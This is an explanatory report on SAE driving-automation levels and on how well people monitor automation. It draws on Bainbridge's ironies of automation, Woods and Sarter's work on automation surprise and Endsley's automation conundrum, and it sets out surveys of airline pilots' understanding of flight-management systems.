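# Whether people can understand automated vehicles, and what happens when operators become monitors

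## Levels of driving automation and what the human still does

Driving automation is the hardware and software that performs part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. As a vehicle takes on more of this work, the person responsible for it shifts from operating it to monitoring it, as airline pilots did decades earlier. Monitoring means watching the automation work, noticing its errors and correcting them. The software also becomes harder to follow. These changes raise the questions of whether transport automation has outgrown the understanding of the people who use it, build it and investigate its accidents, and how well people perform as its monitors. The two questions are linked because a monitor who does not know what the automation should be doing has little chance of noticing when it does something else.

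The answers depend on how much of the driving the vehicle does, which is usually described with a scale from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes industry standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the vehicle drives itself wherever a person could. At Level 1 the vehicle handles either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does when it keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so one car may have a Level 2 feature for the open motorway and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, and the driver's job changes with whichever is switched on.

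### One motorway trip at four levels

| | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when something goes wrong | Warning the human gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving (Level 0) | Driver | Driver | Driver | Whatever the road gives |
| Partial automation (Level 2) | Vehicle | Driver | Driver, at once and unprompted | None guaranteed |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | Vehicle | Vehicle | Driver, on request | Usually an alert, then at least several seconds |
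| Driverless operation (Level 4) | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | None needed |

A driver might join a motorway, follow a lorry for an hour, cross a stretch where the lane markings have worn away, and then reach a crash where police are sending traffic down the exit. If she is driving manually, she handles all of it. Her car may have automatic emergency braking, but SAE International classifies such systems as Level 0 because they act only momentarily and she still does the driving.

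With a Level 2 feature on, the car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. The feature can recognise only some events, and the driver must handle the rest. If the car begins to drift where the lane markings fade, the driver has to notice and steer, and the definition of Level 2 does not guarantee an alert. SAE International does not class such a lapse as a system failure when it stems from the inherent limits of the design. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the public a simple rule, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

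At Level 3 she may look away. The car can cross a short gap in the markings by using its map, its other sensors or the vehicle in front, but if the gap goes on too long it issues a request to intervene. It does the same at the crash scene, and she takes the wheel. After the alert, the car must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" to give her time to take over. SAE International gives no more exact figure. During the hour behind the lorry she does not have to monitor anything, but she has to be receptive, which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm when it rings without having watched it beforehand. Receptivity also covers some events that come with no alert. She must respond if a tyre bursts and she feels the car pull hard to one side, but she is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror. If she ignores a request for too long, the vehicle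 may have a last-resort function that stops it in its path.

While a Level 4 motorway feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. If the system develops a serious fault, the car moves out of the active lanes and stops by itself. As the motorway ends, the car may prompt the person to drive, but if they sleep through the prompt, it must still bring itself to a safe stop. It may also delay handing back control when they ask for it. A car in driverless operation may have nobody on board, though it can often call on remote staff for advice in situations it cannot manage.

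These roles are assigned, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 or 2 still has the role of driver in SAE International's terms, but is neglecting it. The manufacturer sets the level through the car's design and instructions, and road testing cannot reveal it. Each level defines what the human should do, but the scale does not assess whether people can do it.

### Supervisory control

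Engineers studied this kind of work long before it appeared in cars. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a person sets the machine's goals, watches it and intervenes, instead of operating it moment by moment. For instance, an operator might command an arm to unscrew a nut, watch the computer carry out the movements, and take over if the nut jammed.

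Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) describes supervisory control as two loops. In the lower loop, a computer acts on the physical process and receives measurements from it. In the upper loop, the human gives the computer commands and receives reports. The human does six things in the upper loop: plan, teach the computer by giving it commands, monitor its execution, discover when it has failed or finished, intervene, and learn from experience. Sheridan's undated essay *Automation* gives nearly the same list, with "diagnosing" problems in place of discovering them.

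Monitoring is one of the six tasks on the list, although it takes up most of the driver's time on a motorway. At Level 2 the driver does all six. She plans when she picks a route and judges whether the feature suits the road and the weather, and she teaches when she sets a speed and a following distance. She then monitors, discovers that the car is drifting, intervenes, and may remember the place next time. A poor plan can make good monitoring almost useless, for example if she switches the feature on where it was never meant to work. SAE International uses "supervise" more narrowly, to mean monitoring the feature, correcting it and doing the rest of the driving. It treats choosing when to switch the feature on as a separate duty and does not include learning among the driver's duties.

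Level 3 frees the driver from monitoring but still requires her to intervene, so she may have to take over in a situation she has not been following. At Level 4, the passenger does little besides choose the destination. Partial automation has a different problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 when she argued that automation leaves people to monitor and intervene but prepares them badly for both tasks.

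### Understood by whom, and in what respect

To test whether an automated vehicle is too complex to understand, we have to specify who needs to understand it. A driver or pilot has seconds to work out what the vehicle is doing, using a few displays and some memory of past trips. An engineer at the manufacturer has the software, the test results and months to study them. A crash investigator has to explain a single event afterward, using whatever the vehicle recorded.

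A claim that someone understands the automation should also specify what they understand. They may understand what it is doing now, why it is doing it, what it will do next, or where it fails, and can understand any of these without the others. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers who had owned cars with driver-assistance systems for at least six months. One had concluded that his Tesla would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone". Another reported that his car would try to stop at the crest of a hill because it could not detect that the road continued. These beliefs may be useful for predicting where the car fails, but the explanations attached to them are guesses that the drivers had no means of checking. Twelve of the 16 drove Teslas, and Perry and Ammari recruited partly on Reddit and at charging stations, so the interviews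 are better evidence of what kinds of theories drivers form than of how common any theory is.

Different jobs call for different kinds of understanding. A Level 2 driver could in principle supervise the car without knowing why it acts as it does, provided she knew what it was doing and where it was likely to go wrong. In practice, knowing the reasons helps her anticipate problems in new places. If she knows that low sun can blind a camera, she can expect trouble on a road she has never driven. A Level 4 passenger, like a train passenger, can ride safely knowing almost nothing about how the vehicle works. An investigator who cannot establish why a car acted may be unable to recommend a repair.

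A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does, when it does it and where it fails. It may include facts, pictures or "if this, then that" rules, any of which may be wrong.

Sheridan put that last point in mathematical form by separating knowledge from calibration. Knowledge, in his sense, is how far a person's expectations have narrowed. Suppose a car approaching a stationary lorry might do one of four things: brake, steer round it, hand back control, or drive on. A driver with no idea which to expect has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. A driver certain that it will brake has none, and so has gained 2 bits of knowledge, the maximum, whether or not the car brakes. Calibration compares the expectations with the truth. One measure Sheridan gives is

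$$C = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where *p* is the probability the driver gives to each outcome and *q* is the true one. The larger *C* is, the worse the match. If the driver gives "drives on" a probability of zero and it happens even one time in a thousand, *C* is infinite. Sheridan adds that a person who reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can never move off a zero, whatever the evidence. Real drivers are not Bayesian calculators and a near miss does change minds. Still, the sum picks out the dangerous case, which is the driver with a definite and mistaken idea, and it shows why asking drivers how confident they are cannot measure whether they understand.

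The term "mode" recurs in research on monitoring. A mode is a setting of the automation that determines what the system will do and what it leaves to the human. Engadget's road test, *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, describes an icon whose hands turned from green to grey when the driver could let go of the wheel. The reviewer struggled to see the icon in bright sun, and the steering wheel hid it on the instrument panel.

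Situation awareness means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. A driver who sees a car in the mirror but does not notice how fast it is approaching still lacks situation awareness.

A silent failure is an error that the automation neither detects nor signals. During the same test, the Mercedes began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching car, and the Engadget reviewer had to grab the wheel. A distracted driver would have received no alert.

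### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot see or follow why it acts as it does. Perry and Ammari borrow from Burrell's 2016 work on machine learning, which divides opacity into three kinds by source, and argue that cars have all three.

Secrecy is the simplest reason people can't understand an automated vehicle. A manufacturer may know exactly how large a gap its software requires before a lane change but choose not to publish the figure, leaving drivers and outside investigators without it.

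Even when information about an automated car is public, many people lack the expertise to understand what it implies. Suppose a manual states that the car's radar discounts stationary objects. An engineer would infer that the car may not brake for a parked fire engine, but many drivers would not. General education doesn't help much. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees, who had a doctorate, could only guess, perhaps correctly, that his car did not get "enough input" to keep going on the empty roads of North Dakota and Montana.

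The remaining source is the learned model itself. Some cars use an end-to-end driving model, a single neural network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path or controls. An engineer can have every number in such a network and still be unable to say why the car braked. Disclosure would end secrecy, and teaching or better displays might make up for missing expertise, but these measures would do little to explain a model that its own makers cannot interpret.

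### What was on sale and in service in late 2026

Driverless taxis had become an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its taxis to the public in 14 cities by September, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. By December it served 15 markets and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla's fleet was smaller but growing fast. Texas had 42 registered autonomous Teslas in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

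The two German makers that pioneered Level 3 have since dropped it from updated models. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic and later 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The American version worked at up to 40 mph on approved motorways, in daylight and good weather. The 2026 S-Class came without it. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* reports that BMW sold a Level 3 system for German motorways, at up to 60 km/h, from 2024 to the middle of 2026, then dropped it from the updated 7 Series because too few people bought it. Both companies are still developing Level 3, but in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, described Level 4 as the next big aim and did not expect it in a production Mercedes until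 after 2030.

In the meantime Mercedes and BMW are putting their effort into Level 2, the level of General Motors's Super Cruise. Cost is part of the reason. A Level 3 car has to stay under control after a fault until the driver takes over, so Mercedes's Drive Pilot carried duplicate steering, brakes, power supply and some sensors. BMW's head of development told reporters that not every customer would pay for such equipment. At Level 2 the driver provides much of the backup. BMW's hands-off assistant runs at up to 130 km/h. Mercedes's equivalent was due to reach selected owners in California in December 2026 and the rest of the country in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. It works at up to 85 mph, more than twice the limit of the American Drive Pilot, and the driver has to watch the road throughout.

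## Theory: why automation leaves people monitoring, and why that is hard

The best-known argument about why people make poor monitors comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses operators in industrial control rooms, with a few examples from the flight deck and none from the road. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate partly because they think operators are unreliable, yet the more advanced the control system becomes, the more may depend on the remaining operator.

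### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that a designer who distrusts operators automates every task he can and leaves them the ones he cannot think how to automate. Operators get these tasks whether or not people are good at them, and the designer may give little thought to helping with them. Designers also make mistakes, which operators then have to deal with. Bainbridge thought such mistakes could be a major source of trouble, but she had no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish.

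The operator still has to watch that the automation is working and take over when it is not. Taking over requires skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a novice, and when a reading looks odd he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was clumsy. By the time he takes over, something has usually gone wrong, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

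Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Operators learn it mainly by controlling the process and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants then relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have. Most people who use Level 2 features today learned to drive without them, so the same concern applies to future drivers whose first car has one.

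The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used that time to work out what was likely to happen next and what they might do about it, which they could not learn from a glance at the instruments. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information to act on.

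Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

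Finally, Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed it because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's sense of what is acceptable may not be good enough either. She concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task".

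That conclusion holds only where the computer is better than the person at the decisions the person has to check. A driver may buy a lane-keeping feature because three hours of steering is tedious. She can judge whether the car is in its lane about as well as the car can, so her difficulty is staying attentive. When software chooses a gap in dense traffic after tracking dozens of vehicles in every direction, she also has trouble judging the choice, because she cannot see everything it depended on.

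Bainbridge wrote that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them using methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even when another method would be more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement began. A car built on this principle might change lanes only after signalling for several seconds, and only into gaps its driver would have chosen. It would move through traffic more slowly. An end-to-end driving model could be held to the same pace and gaps, but it has no sequence of readable steps to trace.

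### Automation surprise

Bainbridge's operator fails largely because he is out of practice or has stopped paying attention. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) found that even alert, well-trained pilots can lose track of the automation. They drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports to explain automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

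A surprise usually starts well before anyone notices it. A pilot enters an instruction that means something different in the current mode, or the automation changes mode by itself, based on its internal logic and sensor readings. The crew then expects the aircraft to do something other than what it is set to do. They may not notice anything wrong until, for example, the aircraft flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays, so they may have too little time to recover.

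Automation is most likely to surprise its user when it acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Designers had given flight computers more autonomy and authority over the aircraft without improving the feedback to match. Adding data to a display does not necessarily help. Woods and Sarter use "observability" to mean how easily a person can extract meaning from displayed data, and they rated the observability of the mode labels on the main flight display as very low. One pilot told them that changes could creep in unless you stared at the display.

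Poor feedback can also hide a developing fault. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, the autopilot may correct for the imbalance while the crew see steady flight. The correction grows until the autopilot nears its limit, and the crew take over late, when the aircraft is already hard to control. Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy transfer of control". A human pilot would probably mention that the aircraft was getting harder to hold level. Bainbridge had noticed the same effect in industrial plants, where automatic control could hide a fault until the trend was beyond recovery, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

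On this account, a remedy has to tell the driver which mode the car is in and how close the steering is to its limit, as well as keep the driver attentive. A camera that makes sure the driver is looking at the road addresses only Bainbridge's worry about attention.

### The automation conundrum

Human factors researcher Mica Endsley argued in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that as automation becomes more extensive and more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. She called this the automation conundrum. According to *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), she attributes it to complacency when nothing is going wrong, too much trust and boredom, all of which get worse as the automation improves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who oversee AI agents.

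Marketing can add to the effect. Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between a supervised Level 2 feature and a driverless one. Drivers who overrate the feature may not see why they have to keep watching.

Some experimental evidence supports part of the conundrum. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their earlier analysis of 18 studies that varied how much of a task the automation did. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when it failed. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The analysis concerned the amount of automation, whereas Endsley's claim is also about its reliability. Few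 of the studies used real operators in realistic settings.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation in that study, a computerised guide to operating procedures, never failed. Instead, a valve in the simulated plant failed, and a good guide might well help operators deal with a stuck valve. They also questioned whether the study had enough crews to detect a difference, and pointed out that the operators' own ratings did fit the effect. These objections are reasonable, but they show only that the study was a weak test. Wickens and colleagues themselves regard the question as open for complex work settings.

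### When a worse monitor still makes a safer pair

The conundrum concerns how likely a driver is to correct an error once it happens. Safety also depends on how often errors happen, so a driver can become worse at monitoring while she and the car together become safer. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Invented system | Miles between errors | Share of errors the driver misses | Miles between uncorrected errors |
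|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 15% | About 6,700 |

System B makes a hundredth as many errors as System A, but its driver misses 20 times the share of them, so uncorrected errors are a fifth as common. System C makes a tenth as many errors as A, but its driver misses 15 times the share, so uncorrected errors are 1.5 times as common as with A. A manufacturer that improved its software from A to C and then to B would make its customers less safe before making them safer.

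Let *e* be the number of errors per mile and *m* the share the driver misses. The rate of uncorrected errors is

$$U = e \times m$$

A new system is worse than an old one when its *U* is larger, which rearranges to

$$\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{m_{\text{old}}} > \frac{e_{\text{old}}}{e_{\text{new}}}$$

Better software makes the driver and software together less safe only if the share of errors the driver misses rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. That share can't exceed 100%, so a driver who starts by missing 1% of errors can get at most 100 times worse. System B, with errors 100 times rarer than A's, could therefore never do worse than A, even if its driver slept the whole way. The risk comes from moderate improvements to a system that people were supervising well.

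*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same product of two rates to test vehicles with a human supervisor on board. It concludes that a company has to show both that the pattern of failures suits human supervision and that the supervisor is alert and competent. By the arithmetic above, a company whose software has just become ten times better has no grounds for relaxing its rules for test drivers, and may need stricter ones.

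The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. System A might mostly drift towards the lane markings, while B's rare errors might include driving at full speed towards a stationary lorry. If B's average uncorrected error did more than five times as much harm as A's, B would be more dangerous than A. The calculation also doesn't compare either system with a person driving manually.

As the software improves and errors become rarer, it also becomes harder to measure *m*, and so to know how well people supervise the system. Researchers would have to record 10,000 miles of driving to observe 100 errors by System A, and about a million miles to observe as many by System B.

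### Reasons or warning signs

If every failure came with a clear and early warning, a monitor could respond to the warning without knowing why the failure occurred. Level 3 automation depends largely on this idea.

Level 2 gives no such guarantee. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human Factors*, note that its drivers typically have to take over very quickly, perhaps within a second, and often before the system detects a problem. Woods and Sarter found that simple alarms, which sound when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, often come too early or too late. They wanted feedback that gradually grew stronger as the automation began to have difficulty. This feedback would not need to explain the automation's reasoning. A driver who could see that her car was steering harder and harder against a crosswind would know to take the wheel.

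A driver can see through the windscreen that the car is leaving its lane, whereas Bainbridge's control-room operators knew the process mostly through instruments. But the driver may see a problem too late. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, normally starts to brake gently 150 metres before a stopped lorry, but this time does not. The driver needs about 64 metres to stop if she brakes hard, plus another 30 if she takes a second to react. That leaves her 56 metres, or just under two seconds, to decide that the car is not going to brake. If she already knew that it often fails to respond to stationary vehicles, she could brake as soon as she saw the lorry.

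A driver most needs to know why the car did something when she would have done something else. If the car brakes sharply on what looks like an empty road, it may have made a mistake, or it may have detected a pedestrian she can't see. She can't tell which from the braking alone. If she always trusts the car, she will sometimes let it stop needlessly in front of fast traffic, and if she always overrides it, she will sometimes cancel necessary braking.

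Woods and Sarter argue that people need ways to direct a machine as well as see its reasoning. Otherwise, when they see a problem with what it intends to do, they can change the plan only by taking over completely, often while the situation is getting worse. If a driver could tell the car to stay in the right-hand lane for the next mile, she could change its plan without taking the wheel.

### From the control room to the car

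Bainbridge's advice on takeovers depends on whether the process can stop and how quickly a failure develops. She thought the system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable. If the operator has several minutes, he can work out the problem and act. If a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. She wrote that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

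Which part of this advice applies to a car depends on the situation. A car can stop in a car park, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and the driver has seconds at most to respond. For cases between these, Bainbridge allowed that operators might "buy time" with manual responses they had practised until they were automatic. Most drivers can brake and steer this way, but she also required the practice to cover every category of failure, and driving lessons don't cover all the ways a Level 2 feature can fail.

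Two of her other premises apply less strongly to cars. Drivers who use a Level 2 feature on the motorway still steer through towns, so their skills are less likely to fade. They can also see most of what matters on the road at a glance, while a plant operator may need a quarter of an hour to get a feel for the process. Her points about vigilance apply almost unchanged, since people struggle to keep their attention on a scene where little happens, such as an uneventful motorway.

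The ability to stop helps only when the car detects that it should stop. A Level 4 car that meets a confusing set of roadworks can often pull up and wait for remote assistance, but if it wrongly classifies a lorry as open road, nothing prompts it to stop. Nobody on board is watching for errors the car doesn't detect, so *m* in the earlier calculation is 1. A driverless car with System B's software would have an uncorrected error every 10,000 miles, compared with every 50,000 miles when B's inattentive driver is monitoring it. Its makers would have to cut errors to a fifth to match that rate without a driver.

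Young and Stanton, in *To automate or not to automate*, describe an argument for skipping partial automation. Under the "cliff-edge" principle, designers wait to automate a safety-critical task until the system can take it over completely. Waymo followed a similar course with cars. The argument is strong if the partial systems on sale resemble System C and weak if they resemble System B, because drivers would then go without a safety benefit while they waited. Another way to avoid the monitoring problem is shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer at the same time, so the driver never becomes a mere observer. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, compare this with the usual arrangement of handing control back and forth, and list loss of situation awareness and skill among the pitfalls of automation.

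### Objections to the theory

Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker have long criticized mainstream research on people and machines. In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), they argue that the field starts from the wrong picture of people because it habitually compares them with machines, which makes people seem slow, variable and unreliable. Engineers then use training, procedures, design and automation to make people less variable. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that this variability keeps most systems running, because people fill the gaps between the work a designer imagined and the work as it is done. In one of their examples, operating-room staff had to relabel, reset and rearrange a new patient monitor before every heart operation, into what they came to call the "normal" screen, so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

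Hollnagel and Dekker also think Bainbridge left out the substitution principle, their name for designers' common assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task while everything else stays the same. In practice, the other tasks change too. They call the person designers have in mind "Worker-as-Imagined", someone who mostly complies but turns creative when necessary. The Level 2 driver in the official definitions is much like this worker, since she must stay attentive for hours while nothing happens and then respond correctly within a second.

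Their objection also exposes a weakness in the formula for uncorrected errors, which treats the driver as a component with a fixed miss rate. Drivers also affect how many errors occur. A driver who knows that the car tends to brake at the crest of a hill can prevent the error by switching the feature off beforehand. But drivers also depart from expected behavior in dangerous ways, such as looking at their phones. Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking workers why they do things their own way and what obstacles they face. This may reveal useful habits, but they give no test for telling a helpful departure from a dangerous one.

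Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) came closest to a reply in *Human factors and ergonomics*, where they defended the field against de Winter and Eisma but did not take up the argument about human variability. De Winter and Eisma had cited a 2004 paper in which Dekker and Hollnagel criticised situation awareness as a concept. Endsley and Sasangohar consider that criticism thoroughly debunked by a 2008 paper.

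They do defend situation awareness, on which the conundrum relies, by citing a review by Endsley in which objective measures of it had an average correlation of 0.46 with performance. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, answered with a different analysis that put the figure at 0.26. Squaring the correlations, the measures account for about 21% of the variation in performance by Endsley's figure and 7% by De Winter and Eisma's. De Winter and Eisma add that a positive correlation does not show that situation awareness is distinct from, say, not being distracted. Endsley's prediction could hold without the concept, since researchers can test directly whether drivers of more reliable cars miss more errors.

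De Winter and Eisma argue that decades of warnings in Bainbridge's tradition have proved largely wrong about cars. In 2024 they wrote that Tesla had ignored the warnings, that its drivers now barely needed to intervene, and that there was no sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents as sales grew. Endsley and Sasangohar replied by pointing to recalls and documented deaths. They also objected that American law did not require carmakers to provide detailed accident data, so nobody could properly compare Tesla's automation with manual driving in similar conditions.

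Better crash data would help settle whether these cars are safe, but it could not by itself refute Bainbridge or Endsley. Their argument is about how often drivers miss the car's mistakes, while crashes also depend on how often the car makes them. If the software improved quickly enough, crashes could fall while drivers became steadily worse at supervising it.

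## Surveys and interviews: what pilots and drivers understand

Part of the evidence behind Woods and Sarter's account of automation surprise came from asking pilots about their own aircraft. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a questionnaire they sent to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. It asked about the flight management system, a computer that holds the planned route, altitudes and speeds and can fly them through the autopilot and automatic throttle. Of the 135 pilots who replied, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand, and 39% disagreed. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them.

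Pilots who had flown the aircraft longer reported fewer gaps in their understanding. Among those with under 1,200 hours on it, 51% said there were parts they did not understand and 28% disagreed. Among those with 1,200 hours or more, 67% disagreed. Earlier experience of another computerised cockpit seemed to matter even more, since 11% of the 19 pilots with it reported gaps, against 54% of the 104 without it. But Sarter and Woods compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time. Only 15% of the pilots they approached answered, and pilots with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

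The pilots also described particular incidents. The largest group concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer calculates a descent and flies it. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the calculated path, so they could not tell what the aircraft would do to stay on it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. For example, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb or descent and the speed goes out of range, the automation switches modes to protect the aircraft, and the rate of climb or descent may change dramatically.

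Another 54 reports arose because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and each required the same altitude restriction to be typed in a different format. A pilot who used the wrong format got the message "Invalid Entry", which did not help him find the right one. This often happened under time pressure and sometimes contributed to the aircraft breaking an altitude limit.

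### A descent that did not start

One crew planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and entered that altitude in the computer. Air traffic control then told them to level off at 29,000 feet. They did, but left 31,000 in the computer. When they later reached the point where their display showed the descent should begin, the aircraft kept flying level, even though the autopilot, automatic throttle and vertical navigation were all engaged.

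By the time the pilots had worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the path it had calculated. At that rate, an aircraft would drop from 29,000 feet to sea level in under five minutes. The speed rose to the maximum allowed, and the descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

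The aircraft stayed level because of a number the crew had typed in much earlier. No component had broken, and everything they would normally check suggested that the aircraft was ready to descend. Other pilots told Sarter and Woods that their aircraft had stayed level because they forgot to select a lower altitude on the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons that pilots use to give the autopilot direct targets. The panel's setting overrides the computer's planned descent. A crew whose aircraft stays level therefore has to know about at least two places to look.

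### Recipes before structure

Sarter also sat in on the training of ten crews who were moving to the 737-300. She watched 15 sessions of about three hours each in a stationary simulator, and noted the crews' errors and their conversations with the instructor. In the early sessions, the pilots struggled with basics such as typing data in the right format or finding the right page. These problems had mostly gone by the last three sessions. The remaining errors and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together, such as which events make it change mode by itself.

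A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does during an ordinary takeoff and climb but have difficulty working out what it would do if the crew abandoned the takeoff. Some pilots knew which sequence of entries produced the right result without knowing why it worked. That is enough on most flights, which is one reason the gaps in their understanding persist. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots who can work around a part of the system they do not understand have less and less reason to learn it. Many pilots treated the mode control panel as a separate machine they could "escape" to when the computer became too complicated, although a setting on one can override the other.

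Six of the ten crews paired a pilot who knew computerised cockpits with one who did not, and the newcomer also sometimes held back questions because he felt he was slowing the training down. If pilots hold back in a classroom, where the purpose is to learn, some may well hide their confusion on a questionnaire that reaches them through their employer.

### More surprise than admitted ignorance

Sarter and Woods took their two statements from an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots by Earl Wiener of the University of Miami. The Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation put similar statements to a much larger group for its *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998). It distributed 5,023 forms through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and got 1,268 back.

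| Pilots surveyed | Automation still surprises them | There are modes they do not understand |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener: Boeing 757, over a year on the aircraft | About 55% | About 20% |
| Sarter and Woods: Boeing 737-300 | 67% | 45% |
| Bureau of Air Safety Investigation: mostly Boeing and Airbus | 61% | 15% |

Pilots in the surveys reported similar rates of surprise but different levels of understanding. Experience may explain some of the difference. The Australian bureau's captains had flown their current type for an average of 2,776 hours and its first officers for 1,829, while Sarter and Woods's pilots averaged 944. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Sarter and Woods asked about "modes and features", while the bureau asked only about modes, and a pilot who knows every mode may still be unsure about a feature he never uses.

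In all three surveys, more pilots reported being surprised than admitted to a gap in their knowledge. Pilots can be surprised by something they understand. In a later survey, a Dutch pilot described how an aircraft can turn back towards the start of an approach when the crew programs a new one. He said it was clear why this happened, but it still surprised him for a fraction of a second. Other pilots may have had a gap in their knowledge and not connected it with the surprise.

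In the same bureau survey, 73% of pilots said they had at some time selected the wrong mode by accident, and 31% said that modes could change without adequate indication. One complained that the labels for two vertical navigation modes looked too much alike. Yet only 11% said they did not always know which mode the automation was in. These answers are compatible if pilots catch their slips quickly. But mode confusion means acting on a mistaken belief about the mode, and pilots who hold such a belief would sincerely say they knew the mode. Here too, pilots can report only the mistakes they discovered.

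Comparisons between groups also need care. Airbus captains were more likely than Boeing captains to report surprises (68% against 55%), but the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation noted that the Boeing pilots had considerably more hours on their aircraft. Some of the difference may therefore reflect experience rather than how hard the cockpits were to follow.

### Malfunction or misunderstanding

Surveys and interviews can establish how often automation surprises pilots, and how much those surprises matter, more easily than whether the pilots understood them. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. In nine out of ten cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage.

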